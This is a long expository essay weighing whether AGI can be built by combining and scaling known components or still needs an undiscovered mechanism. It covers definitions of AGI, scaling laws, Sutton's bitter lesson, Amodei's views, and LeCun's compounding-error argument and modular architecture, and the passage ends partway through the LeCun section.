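# Does AI research already have the pieces of AGI, or are crucial ones missing?

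## What the two scenarios say

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system with roughly the breadth of human cognitive ability. It sounded far-fetched a decade ago. Many of the largest AI organisations now aim to build it within the next ten years, according to Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) in *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report. Researchers disagree about what kind of work remains. In the assembly scenario, they already know every mechanism that an AGI needs, and they still have to combine them, scale them up and make them run reliably. In the missing-piece scenario, at least one necessary mechanism is still undiscovered, and combining and scaling the known ones will fall short of AGI until researchers find what is missing.

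Neither scenario implies a date for AGI, since assembling the known parts could take decades of engineering and someone could find a missing piece next month. The burdens of proof are also unequal. Someone defending the missing-piece scenario needs only one gap, but has to show that no arrangement of known parts would do the same job. Defending the assembly scenario requires ruling out every gap, including those nobody has thought of, and it is hard to see how anyone could do that conclusively without building an AGI.

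### The parts of a present-day system

The systems under debate are built around a language model, a neural network that assigns probabilities to the possible continuations of a text. The network is a very large mathematical function with adjustable numbers called weights. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) writes the probability of a continuation $y$, given the text so far $x$ (the prompt), as $p_\theta(y \mid x)$, where $\theta$ stands for the weights. The model handles text in tokens, fragments of about four characters.

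Developers set a model's weights in stages. In pre-training, the model predicts the next token across an enormous body of text, and an algorithm repeatedly adjusts the weights to make the tokens that actually came next more probable. In reinforcement learning, which comes later, the model attempts tasks and receives a reward when it succeeds, and the algorithm makes whatever led to the reward more likely. Developers use reinforcement learning, among other things, to produce reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. Those steps go back into the model as input, so a hard problem can receive more computation than an easy one.

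Once the model is deployed, its weights normally stay fixed, and it retains nothing between calls. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that chatbots seem to remember a conversation because the surrounding software feeds the past exchange back in with each new message. This software, called the harness, also connects the model to tools. To search the web or run a program, the model writes a command, and the harness executes it and adds the result to the text. A model that works towards a goal in this loop is called an agent. The context window is the text a model can take into account at one time. When the history grows too long, the harness can replace it with a shorter summary, a step called compaction.

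Each of these is a piece, which here means a mechanism, an architecture (the layout of a network) or a training method that people use to build a system. The dispute is over whether the pieces already known are enough for AGI.

### What counts as AGI

Whether the existing pieces are enough depends on how AGI is defined. OpenAI's 2018 charter defines it as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This definition doesn't depend on how the system does the work. The company's newer principles put less weight on AGI, according to heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026).

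Other definitions compare AI with a person across a range of cognitive tasks. Genewein and colleagues define AGI as a system that matches the median human on most of them. Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, use a well-educated adult as the standard and score AI systems against it. They take ten broad abilities from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a model of human intelligence that psychologists derived from a century of test results. Each ability counts for 10% of the score and is measured with tasks adapted from human tests. OpenAI's GPT-4 scored 27% and its successor GPT-5 scored 57%, with full marks in mathematics and zero in long-term memory storage. Hendrycks and colleagues warn against relying on the total, because a system could score 90% and still be unable to store long-term memories. They also say that they are not measuring economic value.

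François Chollet's *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) instead defines intelligence as efficiency at acquiring skills. This depends on how much skill a system gains over a range of tasks, given what it knew at the start, how much experience it had and how far the tasks differ from that experience. Skill alone is weak evidence of intelligence, since a developer with unlimited training data can get a high score at almost any one task. ARC Prize, an organisation that runs tests built on this idea, defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can.

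The choice of definition can reverse the answer. A company might train a model for every occupation in turn, each time on millions of worked examples, and end up with a system that outperforms people at most paid work. That system would be an AGI under OpenAI's charter, and known pieces would have been enough to build it. It may not be one by Chollet's measure, because it needed millions of examples to learn a job that a human apprentice learns in a few months. The mechanism that lets the apprentice learn so quickly could still be undiscovered.

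Something like this happened in September 2026, when OpenAI released a model called GPT-6 Astra. Franzen (2026), in *'Welcome to the AGI era'*, reported that the company saw the release as the likely start of AGI and quoted the charter's definition alongside. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) objects that neither OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, nor Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia, who also announced that AGI had arrived, had named a definition or a test. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that, in unfamiliar turn-based games that come without instructions, Astra needed fewer actions than the median human player on 96% of the levels. ARC Prize still declined to call it AGI, on the grounds that the games, unlike the real world, have fixed rules and closed goals.

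Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google told Musser, in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, that AGI arrived with the first large language models, which would mean the assembly scenario has already come true. He argues that generality is separate from level of intelligence. A pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, while those early models were general but barely articulate. Joscha Bach, who has worked on AGI for far longer than the present companies have, told Musser that a truly intelligent system would be more compact than a person and would have read far less. In his view, today's systems do not yet qualify as AGI, whatever they score.

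Chollet's definition also changes what one should examine. In his formal scheme, an intelligent system produces "skill programs", each a frozen version of what the system can do at one task. In his example, a training algorithm for games is the intelligent system, and the finished network it outputs is only a skill program. Applied strictly to language models, the definition requires assessing the whole training process rather than the model with its weights fixed. But a reasoning model can also work out the rules of a new game within its context window, without changing its weights, so the frozen model does some learning too. Much of the disagreement is about whether that kind of learning is enough.

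### Missing abilities and missing pieces

An ability is something a system can do, and a piece is something its builders put in, such as a mechanism. A missing ability is weak evidence of a missing piece, though people often argue this way. The ability may be absent because nobody has connected the known parts properly, trained them on the right data, or made them large enough.

ARC Prize tested Astra with two harnesses. In the standard one, the model carries forward only the notes it saves, and its best score was 62.7%. The second preserved the model's reasoning state between requests and used compaction, and the best score was 99.9%. The model had needed better handling of its own past work, but an observer who saw only the first result might have concluded that it lacked some mechanism for modelling unfamiliar worlds.

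A machine also does not need to produce an ability by the same mechanism as a person. Musser points out that people with brain damage can lose their words and still do mathematics or play chess, so language is a separate faculty in humans. Agüera y Arcas told him that language models have no clean separation between language and reasoning. So the fact that humans have a certain component does not establish that an AGI needs it.

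It can also be a mistake to assume that a system with a given component has the capabilities people want from it. Current systems can store and edit information, but *A Taxonomy of Cognitive Capability Gaps in Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) finds that they do not reliably revise their beliefs in a coherent way under uncertainty, so they still lack much of what people want from memory.

Suppose an agent spends Monday working on a company's software and discovers that a certain test always fails unless someone restarts the database first. On Tuesday it runs the test, sees the failure and investigates from scratch, because Monday's discovery existed only in the context window, and the agent now has the same weights and a fresh window. *The Hitchhiker's Guide* gives 128,000 tokens as the limit for GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, and about 670,000 tokens as the length of a typical book. Later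 windows may be longer, but an agent that works for days on end will eventually fill a window of any fixed size.

One repair is a notes file. The harness prompts the agent to write down what it learns, saves the file, and on Tuesday puts the relevant lines in the context window. Text files and search are old technology, so if they restore the ability, closing the gap only required putting existing pieces together.

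The other fix is to change the network's weights so that they retain Monday's lesson. This is called continual learning, which means gaining lasting knowledge and skills after the initial training ends, without losing earlier ones. The obstacle is catastrophic forgetting. A network stores everything it has learned in the same weights, so training on a new task overwrites values that old tasks relied on. A method that let a large model learn from each day's work for years without this forgetting would be a new mechanism. If AGI turned out to need it, the missing-piece scenario would be right.

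A notes file is surely enough for the database lesson, which fits in a sentence. It is less clear that a file could hold what an employee learns in a year, because the employee could not write much of it down. Hendrycks and colleagues call long context windows and document search "capability contortions", workarounds that use one strength to hide a weakness elsewhere. They argue that long contexts are inefficient, can overload the model's attention and fail on tasks that need weeks of accumulated experience. The alternative they sketch is a small add-on set of weights that keeps adjusting to new experience. It builds on an existing technique called LoRA, so even a fix inside the network might be a matter of assembling existing parts.

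Whether the notes file is good enough again depends on the definition of AGI. An employer who judges by finished work will accept the file if the work gets done. Hendrycks and colleagues want evidence of the underlying ability and are wary of substitutes. Chollet's measure would depend on how much experience the agent needs before it performs well, whether it stores the lessons in a file or in its weights.

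### Discovering the pieces, then combining them

In *AI-GAs* (2019), written before the present generation of language models, Jeff Clune argued that most of the field was following a two-phase route without admitting it. In Phase One, researchers discover the building blocks of intelligence, and in Phase Two, someone combines them into one extremely complex machine. Most papers introduced or refined a single block, and almost nobody discussed the second phase.

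Clune doubted both. His "very partial" list of candidate blocks has more than fifty entries, and he asked how long it would take to find the right variant of each, and how many more nobody had invented yet. The list is a little unfair as a case against Phase One, because it mixes mechanisms that a programmer can write down, such as convolution and attention, with abilities, such as causal reasoning and theory of mind (working out what others think). Those abilities might emerge from training without any component of their own.

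His own group's research shows how hard it can be to tell whether a piece is already known. One of its methods learned to avoid catastrophic forgetting across 600 tasks in sequence, an unprecedented number at the time, but the experiment was too small to show whether continual learning is a known piece. If the method, or a relative of it, works in a frontier model once someone pays for the computation, then the piece is known and the rest is scaling, but if it breaks down there and the repair takes a new idea, the piece is still missing.

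Phase Two worried him at least as much. There are a great many ways to combine the blocks, and the blocks interact, so a version of one may work well with some blocks and fail with others. When the machine malfunctions, its engineers have to find the fault among dozens or hundreds of parts, many of them opaque. The most ambitious combinations that Clune could cite had joined around six to thirteen blocks, and researchers could not establish what each block contributed. The usual tool for that is ablation, an experiment that removes or changes one part of a system to measure its effect. But turning each of thirteen blocks on or off gives 8,192 combinations, before anyone varies the settings.

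He also raised the sociological doubt that science rewards small teams that publish a few papers a year, while Phase Two might need something like the Apollo programme. That objection is much less convincing now; Genewein and colleagues describe a field with unprecedented computing power, funding and large coordinated efforts. More money allows more attempts at combining the parts, but it doesn't remove the technical difficulty.

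Clune's alternative was an AI-generating algorithm, which would search for the whole design instead of having people build it by hand. It would rest on what he called three pillars: learning the network's architecture, learning the learning algorithm itself, and generating the environments in which the learner trains. He drew on the history of computer vision, where researchers first programmed whole systems by hand, then designed only the features (detectors for edges or textures) and left the rest to learning, and from about 2012 had systems learn everything from data, with better results. He also argued that the approach has worked once already, because Darwinian evolution, a simple process, produced the human mind, though it took an unfathomable amount of computation. Clune thought this route was more likely to produce AGI first, though he was highly uncertain.

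If Clune is right, the missing-piece scenario has to allow for a search finding the missing mechanism without any person having identified it. But Clune wrote that researchers had done very little on generating environments, which he thought was the hardest pillar of his proposal. Agents had mastered Go by playing against themselves, but playing more Go will not teach an agent to write poetry. Simply rewarding intelligence would not work either, because an IQ test gives no signal to a search that starts from something like bacteria, and a cruder reward can lead the search into a dead end.

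Today's language models fall between his two routes. People still design the architecture and the training methods, as on the manual path, but training now produces much of what the 2019 list assigned to separate blocks.

### Positions in between

Many people take a position between the two scenarios, commonly that one or two pieces are missing and the rest are in place. Park (2026), in *Position*, identifies explicit memory as a missing piece. This is memory for particular facts and events, which in humans depends on a brain region called the hippocampus. Park compares the learning of language models to implicit memory, the gradual absorption of regularities, and argues that long-term planning and symbolic reasoning cannot arise from that alone. He proposes to "integrate" explicit memory, which could fit either scenario. If a database attached to the model meets his requirements, his position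 belongs to the assembly scenario, with explicit memory as a high priority.

*Continual Learning in Transition* (2026) makes continual learning in the most advanced models the first priority. It repeats the argument that this one gap could matter so much because many copies of a model can work at once. If each copy could learn on the job and all could share what they learned, a single system would in effect learn every occupation.

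The number of missing pieces is a poor guide to how close AGI is, even if only one is missing. A machine that needs ten components may do nothing useful with nine, and the tenth could take a week or thirty years to develop. But having the nine can make the tenth easier, because it may only be a modest change to a system that already works, whereas earlier researchers would have needed a full theory of the mind.

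AGI could also arrive through many incremental improvements, without a single decisive discovery. Genewein and colleagues estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of performance has fallen about threefold a year. They attribute this largely to incremental improvements and much less to breakthroughs on the scale of the transformer, the architecture behind present language models. If AGI arrived this way, both camps could claim that it supported their view, because each improvement would be new but none would be decisive.

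The hardest position to place is that all the parts exist but nobody knows how to combine them. One example is the world model, an internal model that predicts how an environment will change, including in response to actions. *Agentic Cognitive Depth* (2026) finds that current agents often contain fragments of one, spread across the prompt, the weights, the databases, the tools and the code that controls the loop, where they are hard to inspect or update. Combining these fragments might be ordinary engineering, or it might require research. *Continual Learning in Transition* proposes training the parts of the harness together with the model instead of building them by hand, and cites an early demonstration, a system called AgentEvolver. It adds that there is not yet a complete theory of continual learning for whole systems of this kind.

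That matters for the scenarios because a training method is itself a piece. If known methods can make the parts work together, even with great effort, the assembly scenario is correct. If training them jointly requires a method that nobody has yet, the missing-piece scenario is correct even though every component already exists.

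## Theoretical arguments that the pieces are in hand

The simplest argument for the assembly scenario is that researchers already have the most important piece, if a training method counts as one. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, takes roughly this view in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026). He writes that developers use a variety of methods, but mostly to harness the intelligence that comes from one much simpler process, training a predictor on a very large body of data.

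### Scaling laws

The argument from scaling has two premises. The first is that prediction error falls in a regular way as models get larger and train on more data. The second is that predicting text well requires the abilities that went into writing it, since a model can't reliably guess the last line of a proof without some grasp of the mathematics. If both hold, developers can get the remaining abilities by continuing to scale, without inventing a new mechanism.

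There is a formula behind the premise about error. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 language models and fitted this law to the results:

$$L(N,D) = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

Here $L$ is the loss, the average negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to each token that actually came next, so a lower loss means better prediction. $N$ is the number of weights in the network and $D$ is the number of tokens it trains on. $E$ is the loss of a perfect predictor, which is above zero because nobody can fully predict what a person will write next. $A/N^{\alpha}$ is the penalty for using a network of limited size, and $B/D^{\beta}$ is the penalty for training it for a limited time on a limited sample. $A$ and $B$ set how large the two penalties are, and the exponents $\alpha$ and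 $\beta$ set how fast they shrink as $N$ and $D$ grow.

Hoffmann and colleagues estimated $E = 1.69$, $A = 406.4$, $B = 410.7$, $\alpha = 0.34$ and $\beta = 0.28$. These constants are historical. They describe one family of models and one dataset from 2022, and they do not carry over to present systems. The team's own test model, Chinchilla, had 70 billion weights and trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, for which the law gives

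$$L = 1.69 + \frac{406.4}{(7 \times 10^{10})^{0.34}} + \frac{410.7}{(1.4 \times 10^{12})^{0.28}} \approx 1.69 + 0.083 + 0.163 \approx 1.94$$

Raising $e$ to the power of the loss gives the perplexity, which is about 7 here. On average, the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among seven equally likely tokens. With ten times the weights and ten times the data, the predicted loss is 1.81, which halves the distance to the floor. Training computation is roughly $6ND$, so this step requires a hundred times as much. Halving the distance again would require about another hundredfold increase in computation.

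Small differences in loss can matter, though. An older model, Gopher, had 280 billion weights but trained on only 300 billion tokens, using about as much computation as Chinchilla. The law gives Gopher a loss of 1.99, only 0.06 higher than Chinchilla's, yet Chinchilla beat it across a large range of tests.

Developers had built models like Gopher partly because of an earlier scaling law, from 2020, under which most of any extra compute should go to model size. With ten times the compute, the model was supposed to be 5.5 times larger and the data only 1.8 times as much. The field followed this law for two years, but the split was wrong. *Agentic Large Language Models* attributes the error to extrapolating from the early part of training runs instead of from finished ones.

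The form of the 2022 law has held up better than its constants. *Amortizing Scaling Law Construction Costs* (2026) still uses it, but warns that a good fit needs near-optimal training runs across a wide range of model sizes and data quantities. *Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models* (2025) fits it to diffusion models, which produce text by refining a whole passage over several steps instead of writing from left to right. The exponents are similar, but these models do best with 2.2 to 6.7 times more training data than Chinchilla's recipe recommends. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) shows mathematically that the rule of thumb of about 20 tokens per weight works because the best ratio of data to model size hardly changes with the compute budget when $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are nearly equal.

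The formula extrapolates poorly, and an argument about AGI has to extrapolate a long way. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) fitted it to smaller runs and used it to predict larger ones, and the predictions got worse as the gap in computation grew. Genewein and colleagues likewise call scaling laws highly predictive over a limited range and note cases where simple ones fail.

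In November 2026 Pachocki published the pretraining losses of OpenAI's models since GPT-3.5, measured on company code that the models had not seen in training. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculate that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since then. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, takes the figures as confirmation that pretraining is still bringing improvements. The figures can't test the scaling law, because plotting loss against release dates doesn't separate the effect of larger models from that of better methods. If better methods account for much of the acceleration, then part of it came from discovery, which should be unnecessary if the argument is right. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*,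 relays a worry from Toby Ord that the shape of the curve is an artefact of measurement. Mowshowitz doubts it, but OpenAI admits that the sample of code is small.

Even if the law holds perfectly, it predicts only a model's average loss, and we can infer very little from that about which abilities the model will have. Suppose one token in 10,000 depends on some crucial ability, such as noticing that an argument has gone wrong. If the model goes from giving the right token a 1% chance to giving it a 99% chance in those cases, its average loss falls by less than 0.0005, so the loss curve would look the same whether or not the ability appeared.

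The record so far fits this objection. According to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026), OpenAI's loss was about 0.99 at GPT-3.5, and its models began to resolve open mathematical problems at about 0.76. Mowshowitz quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky's remark that nobody on Earth had predicted which capabilities would appear at which loss. Pachocki concedes some of this. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) lists the difficulties he names, including that perplexity is not tied to evaluations anyone could act on and that its floor is unknown.

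Models with the same loss can also differ a great deal. Jared Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, who led the work on the 2020 law and is now Anthropic's chief science officer, says that loss can forecast how strong a model will be after pre-training but does not reflect reinforcement learning. The Japanese site oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) sets out Kaplan's figures for four OpenAI models, with scores on Anthropic's internal index of capability:

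| Model | Pre-training loss (approx.) | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4.5 predicts text best of the four models but ranks third in capability. The reasoning models o1 and o3 gained their lead after pre-training, and *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) credits reinforcement learning with much of it. *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* (Ivanov) reports a similar pattern in 19 open-weight reasoning models. Among models with equal perplexity, scores on a capability index rose by 6.9 points a year, about half the 13.3 points a year gained by the best open models.

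Reinforcement learning is also a known piece, so these results are consistent with the assembly scenario. They do undermine the inference from the curve. Someone who looked only at pre-training loss in 2023 could not have foreseen reasoning models, and the curve still doesn't show whether another ingredient of that kind is needed.

### General methods and the "big blob of compute"

A second argument draws on the history of AI research. In *The Bitter Lesson*, Rich Sutton (2019), a founder of modern reinforcement learning, concluded from 70 years of research that general methods which make use of computation work best in the end, by a large margin. He argues that researchers usually work as though the computation available to them were fixed, which makes building in human knowledge look like one of the few ways to improve a system. But computation keeps getting cheaper, and far more of it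 is available soon after a typical project ends. Methods that can use the extra computation then overtake those built on human knowledge. Michael Nielsen, in notes on the essay, identifies search and learning as the methods that can do this.

The assembly scenario requires one more premise, that present systems already are general methods of this kind. If so, whatever they seem to lack, whether planning, causal reasoning or a model of other minds, should come from training, and a researcher who tries to design it by hand will probably do worse than one who waits for more computation.

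Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, reached much the same position before Sutton's essay appeared. He told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, about a document that he wrote in 2017 called "The Big Blob of Compute Hypothesis". It held that clever new techniques matter very little and that only about seven things do:

- the amount of raw computation
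- the quantity of data
- the quality of the data, which must also cover a broad range
- the length of training
- an objective that "can scale to the moon", such as predicting text or earning reward
- two items, normalisation and conditioning, that keep the arithmetic stable in a very large network

Amodei still holds the hypothesis. He says that performance in reinforcement learning now rises with the logarithm of training time, on mathematics contests and a wide variety of other tasks, just as pre-training improved with scale. Patel points out that nobody has published a scaling law for reinforcement learning comparable to those for pre-training.

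A company can buy some items on the list, but not the objective. Text prediction supplies one, and so do mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answer. It is harder to say what the reward should be for writing a novel or planning a mission to Mars. Amodei names such unverifiable tasks as the one place where he has a little fundamental doubt, although he already sees skills carrying over to them from tasks that computers can check. If that transfer is too weak, someone will have to find a new source of reward, and including an objective on the list doesn't mean anyone knows how to build it.

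The larger problem is that the bitter lesson describes a class of methods, not a particular one. It gives good reason to expect that the first AGI will use a general method and a lot of computation. Language models fit that description and hand-written expert systems don't, but an algorithm that nobody has written yet might fit it too. The economist Brad DeLong (2025), in *HOISTED/CROSSPOST*, grants that general methods plus computation keep winning, but asks for what range of problems this holds and what tools would be needed beyond it.

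Sutton himself doubts that language models are the right member of the class. In a 2025 interview with Patel, he granted that they use massive computation but said they also build in a great deal of human knowledge, which his essay had warned against. He expected systems that learn from their own experience to overtake them. Patel later put the objection to Amodei in his own words, which he said might not be Sutton's. The objection was that a system with the core of human learning would not need billions of dollars' worth of data and custom-made practice environments to learn to use Excel or a web browser. The need to build in such skills suggests that developers lack the core algorithm and are "scaling the wrong thing".

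Models train on trillions of tokens, far more words than any human sees, and Amodei accepts that this is a puzzle. He guesses that it doesn't matter, because the practice environments used in reinforcement learning are meant to give models breadth, not to cover every skill. GPT-1 trained on a narrow set of texts, largely fan fiction as he remembers it, and generalised poorly, but GPT-2 trained on a broad sample of the internet and began to generalise. He once gave a model a list of house sizes and prices, and it continued the pattern, in effect fitting a line through the data, though it had never seen that exact task. He expects reinforcement learning to generalise in the same way as it covers more tasks.

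Patel replies with a good question, which is why companies put so much effort into teaching models to use Slack if models can already learn efficiently within their context window. Amodei answers that the companies want general skill, not skill with Slack in particular. His answer is coherent, and it implies that as training broadens, each new kind of software should take less dedicated practice than the last. If developers still have to build an environment for every tool years from now, Sutton's doubt will look much stronger.

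### Sufficiency results

Other theorists have tried to show that known components are enough in principle, and half of their case concerns what a system can compute. A language model by itself can take in only a bounded amount of text, so there are computations it cannot carry out. In *Memory Augmented Large Language Models are Computationally Universal* (2023), Dale Schuurmans connected an existing Google model, Flan-U-PaLM 540B, to an external memory it could read and write, without changing the model's weights. He proved that the combination can compute anything any computer can.

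The proof works by making a language model imitate a Turing machine. This is an idealised computer that reads one symbol at a time from an endless tape, looks up that symbol and its current state in a table of rules, then writes a symbol, moves along the tape and changes state. A universal Turing machine can run any program written on its tape. Schuurmans chose one with 15 states and two symbols, so its table has at most 30 entries. He wrote prompts that make the language model act as the table, and checked that it responds correctly in every case. Simple software passes symbols between the model and the memory. Since the model gets every step right, the system can run for any number of steps.

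David Silver, Satinder Singh, Doina Precup and Richard Sutton argued in *Reward is enough* (2021) that maximising reward in a rich environment is sufficient to produce the abilities people associate with intelligence. For example, a squirrel that maximises the food it eats needs perception to find nuts, memory to recover the ones it buried, and some social sense to keep other squirrels from stealing them. Nobody has to specify these abilities separately, because they all serve the same goal. Silver and his colleagues conjectured that a sufficiently powerful reinforcement learner in a sufficiently complex environment could become an AGI.

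Together, these arguments form a case that no piece of AGI is missing. On this view, human thought is a kind of computation, so some program reproduces it. A language model with a memory can run that program, and reinforcement learning in a rich enough world will reward the system for coming closer to it. Language models, memories and reinforcement learning all exist already.

The weak step in the argument is from being able to run the program to being able to find it. The 30-entry table that Schuurmans had the model imitate is already universal without a language model. Ordinary programming languages are universal too, and programmers have had them since the 1950s, yet nobody concludes that the pieces of AGI were in hand then. The theorem does rule out one kind of missing piece, because it shows that a language model with tools can in principle perform any computation that AGI requires.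 It leaves open whether anyone knows a training method that would lead to the right computation, and whether that computation would finish in a reasonable time.

*Reward is enough* addresses training, but it offers a hypothesis and doesn't guarantee how much experience a learner would need. The amount can be enormous. Suppose a task takes 40 steps with ten options at each, and only one sequence earns the reward. An agent that acts at random succeeds on average once in $10^{40}$ attempts, so in practice it never receives a reward and has nothing to learn from. Current systems avoid this problem because pre-training gives them a good start. A model trained on many proofs may find a correct one in one attempt out of a thousand, and reinforcement learning can build on that. Pre-training no longer solves the problem when it leaves the chance of success close to zero, which is most likely to happen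 with a really unfamiliar kind of problem. Clune's objection to rewarding a bacterium for its score on an IQ test described an extreme version of the same difficulty.

The scaling law separates what a network can represent from what training finds. In Hoffmann and colleagues' derivation, the term with $N$ measures how far the best possible network of a given size falls short of a perfect predictor, and the term with $D$ measures how far actual training falls short of that best network. For Chinchilla, the second shortfall was about twice the first, so even at predicting text, the network could represent a better solution than the one training found.

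### The short recipe

The last argument comes from biology. The human genome has about 3.1 billion base pairs. Each is one of four chemical letters, which takes two bits to record, so the whole genome would fit in about 775 megabytes. An adult brain has on the order of 100 trillion connections between neurons, and recording a single bit about each would take 12.5 terabytes, some 16,000 times more. The genome therefore cannot contain a wiring diagram of the adult brain, and must instead contain a more compact set of rules by which a brain grows and learns. Since those rules produce a general learner, the design of a general learner can be fairly short. AI training programs are short too, and researchers may already have a design that is good enough.

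This argument is persuasive up to its last step. It counts against the view that engineers must specify about as much detail as the brain contains to produce general intelligence. A comparison with chimpanzees adds a little support. Their genome differs from the human one by about 35 million single letters, plus insertions and deletions, and many of those differences probably have no effect on the brain. The human brain is roughly three times as large as a chimpanzee's, so the step from ape to human may have been mostly a scaling up of an existing design. But that supports the assembly scenario only if present AI systems already contain whatever the ape had.

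The genome is also short only in a relative sense, since 775 megabytes is nearly 20 million lines of code at 40 characters a line. Much of the genome does nothing for the brain and some of it is repetitive, so the true recipe must be smaller, but it could still easily hold all of the fifty-odd building blocks on Clune's list, each with its own special machinery. The genome is also only part of the recipe, because it works only inside a living cell that can read it, and the brain it builds needs years among other people to reach adult competence.

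Amodei makes a more careful argument from biology. He told Patel that evolution gives the human brain a great deal before birth, including regions already connected to particular inputs and outputs, whereas a language model starts from random weights. He therefore places pre-training somewhere between evolution and a person's own learning. On that view, the trillions of training tokens partly make up for the head start that humans inherit, which would explain why models need so much more data than children even if the models aren't missing a learning mechanism. But the same facts also fit the view that humans inherit a better learning rule as well, which no amount of text would supply. The size of the genome doesn't show which view is right.

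A short recipe can also be hard to find. There are more than $10^{30}$ different strings of just 100 bits, and a useful learning algorithm is far longer than that. The transformer can be written in a few hundred lines of code, but it took decades of research on neural networks before anyone wrote it in 2017. If a better learning rule exists and is equally short, it would be easy to add to present systems once found, but its shortness is no evidence that anyone has found it yet.

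## Theoretical arguments that a piece is missing

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks who was for years Meta's chief AI scientist, is probably the best-known proponent of the view that a crucial piece is missing. *Highlights from Lex Fridman's interview of Yann LeCun* quotes him as calling language models useful but "missing essential components" for human-level intelligence. One of his arguments can be written as a single line of algebra.

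### Compounding errors

A language model writes one token at a time, and each token it picks becomes part of the input for the next. LeCun pictures the correct answers to a question as the branches of a tree. Let $e$ be the probability that any given token leaves the tree. An answer of $n$ tokens is then correct with probability

$$P(\text{correct}) = (1-e)^n$$

If $e$ is 0.01, the model gets through 100 tokens without a mistake about 37% of the time, and through 500 tokens 0.7% of the time. The Japanese notes page *自己回帰モデルのLLMは必ず誤る* reproduces the posts where LeCun made this argument. He granted that training can reduce $e$ but said it can't eliminate the problem. His remedy was a model that is just as fluent but doesn't generate its answer token by token.

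*Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument* (Miranda, 2026) points out that the formula holds only if errors are independent and the model can never recover from one. The assumption about recovery matters more. If the model, or a program that checks its work, repairs 95% of the errors, the effective error rate drops from 1% to 0.05% per step, and the chance of a correct result at 500 steps rises from 0.7% to about 78%. This only delays the decline, and at 5,000 steps the chance is down to 8%. But later checks may catch a mistake that the first one missed. If an agent goes wrong with probability 1% at each step, and once wrong has a 20% chance of recovering at each step, it will be on course about 95% of the time, however long it works.

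Some errors are permanent, such as deleting the only copy of a file, but a model can recover from a false start in a proof by writing that the last line was wrong and trying something else. A reasoning model can do this many times before it answers, and only the answer has to be right.

The argument also depends on errors being independent. If a model makes no errors on nine questions out of ten and errs on 10% of tokens on the tenth, its average error rate is still 1%, but it answers 90% of questions correctly at 500 tokens, rather than the 0.7% that independence would imply. LeCun's slides include the words "assuming independence of errors", as quoted in PPC Land's *LeCun calls auto regressive LLMs doomed at NYU seminar*. He told Fridman that this was a strong assumption, and Fridman asked whether training might pull a model back towards the truth. Sawtell-Rickson (2025) considers Fridman's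 question a completely reasonable rebuttal in *Autoregressive Errors are Independent?*.

The argument also has to account for the long correct answers that models produce. According to The Decoder, Adam Brown of Google DeepMind pointed out to LeCun that current models solve Mathematical Olympiad problems that were not in their training data. If a model writes 10,000 tokens on the way to a solution and succeeds half the time, the formula implies that $e$ is below 0.00007. So either models can recover from errors or training has made errors extremely rare, and in both cases the formula doesn't set a limit that would prevent AGI. Miranda concludes that the algebra is fine, but that the argument fails as a model of real systems if a version with recoverable errors fits them better.

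Diffusion language models already generate text in another way, so even if LeCun were right about token-by-token generation, the remedy might already exist.

### LeCun's architecture

LeCun makes a better, constructive case in *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022). He starts by observing that a teenager learns to drive in about 20 hours, while the driving systems of the time were still less reliable after millions of simulated practice trials. He attributes this difference to the world model the teenager already has. A learner who knows roughly how heavy objects move can predict, without trying it, that taking a bend too fast will cause a skid.

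He proposed a system of six modules. A set of lecture notes on the design, Dawid and LeCun (2023), *Introduction to Latent Variable Energy-Based Models*, lists the flaws of existing systems that it should cure. The notes don't pair flaws with modules one by one, but the match is fairly clear:

| Module | What it does | Flaw it should fix |
|---|---|---|
| Configurator | Sets up the other modules for the task at hand | Systems can do only the one task they trained for |
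| Perception | Estimates the current state of the world from sensors | Language models know the world only through text |
| World model | Fills in what the senses miss and predicts what will happen next, including after the agent's own actions | Systems lack common sense and need enormous numbers of trials |
| Cost | Measures the agent's discomfort, using hard-wired drives and a trainable "critic" that forecasts future discomfort | Systems depend on labels and rewards from outside |
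| Actor | Looks for the sequence of actions with the lowest predicted cost | Systems spend a fixed amount of computation per answer and cannot plan |
| Short-term memory | Stores past, present and predicted states with their costs | Systems have an incomplete or inconsistent picture of their situation |

To choose an action, the agent first estimates the state of the world. The actor proposes a sequence of actions, the world model predicts the resulting states, and the cost module scores them. Every module is differentiable, so the system can calculate how a small change to the proposed actions would change the score. The actor uses this to improve its plan, carries out the first action, and starts again from the new state. Engineers have controlled machines in much this way since the 1950s, but they wrote the model of the machine themselves. LeCun wants the system to learn the model, mostly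 by observation.

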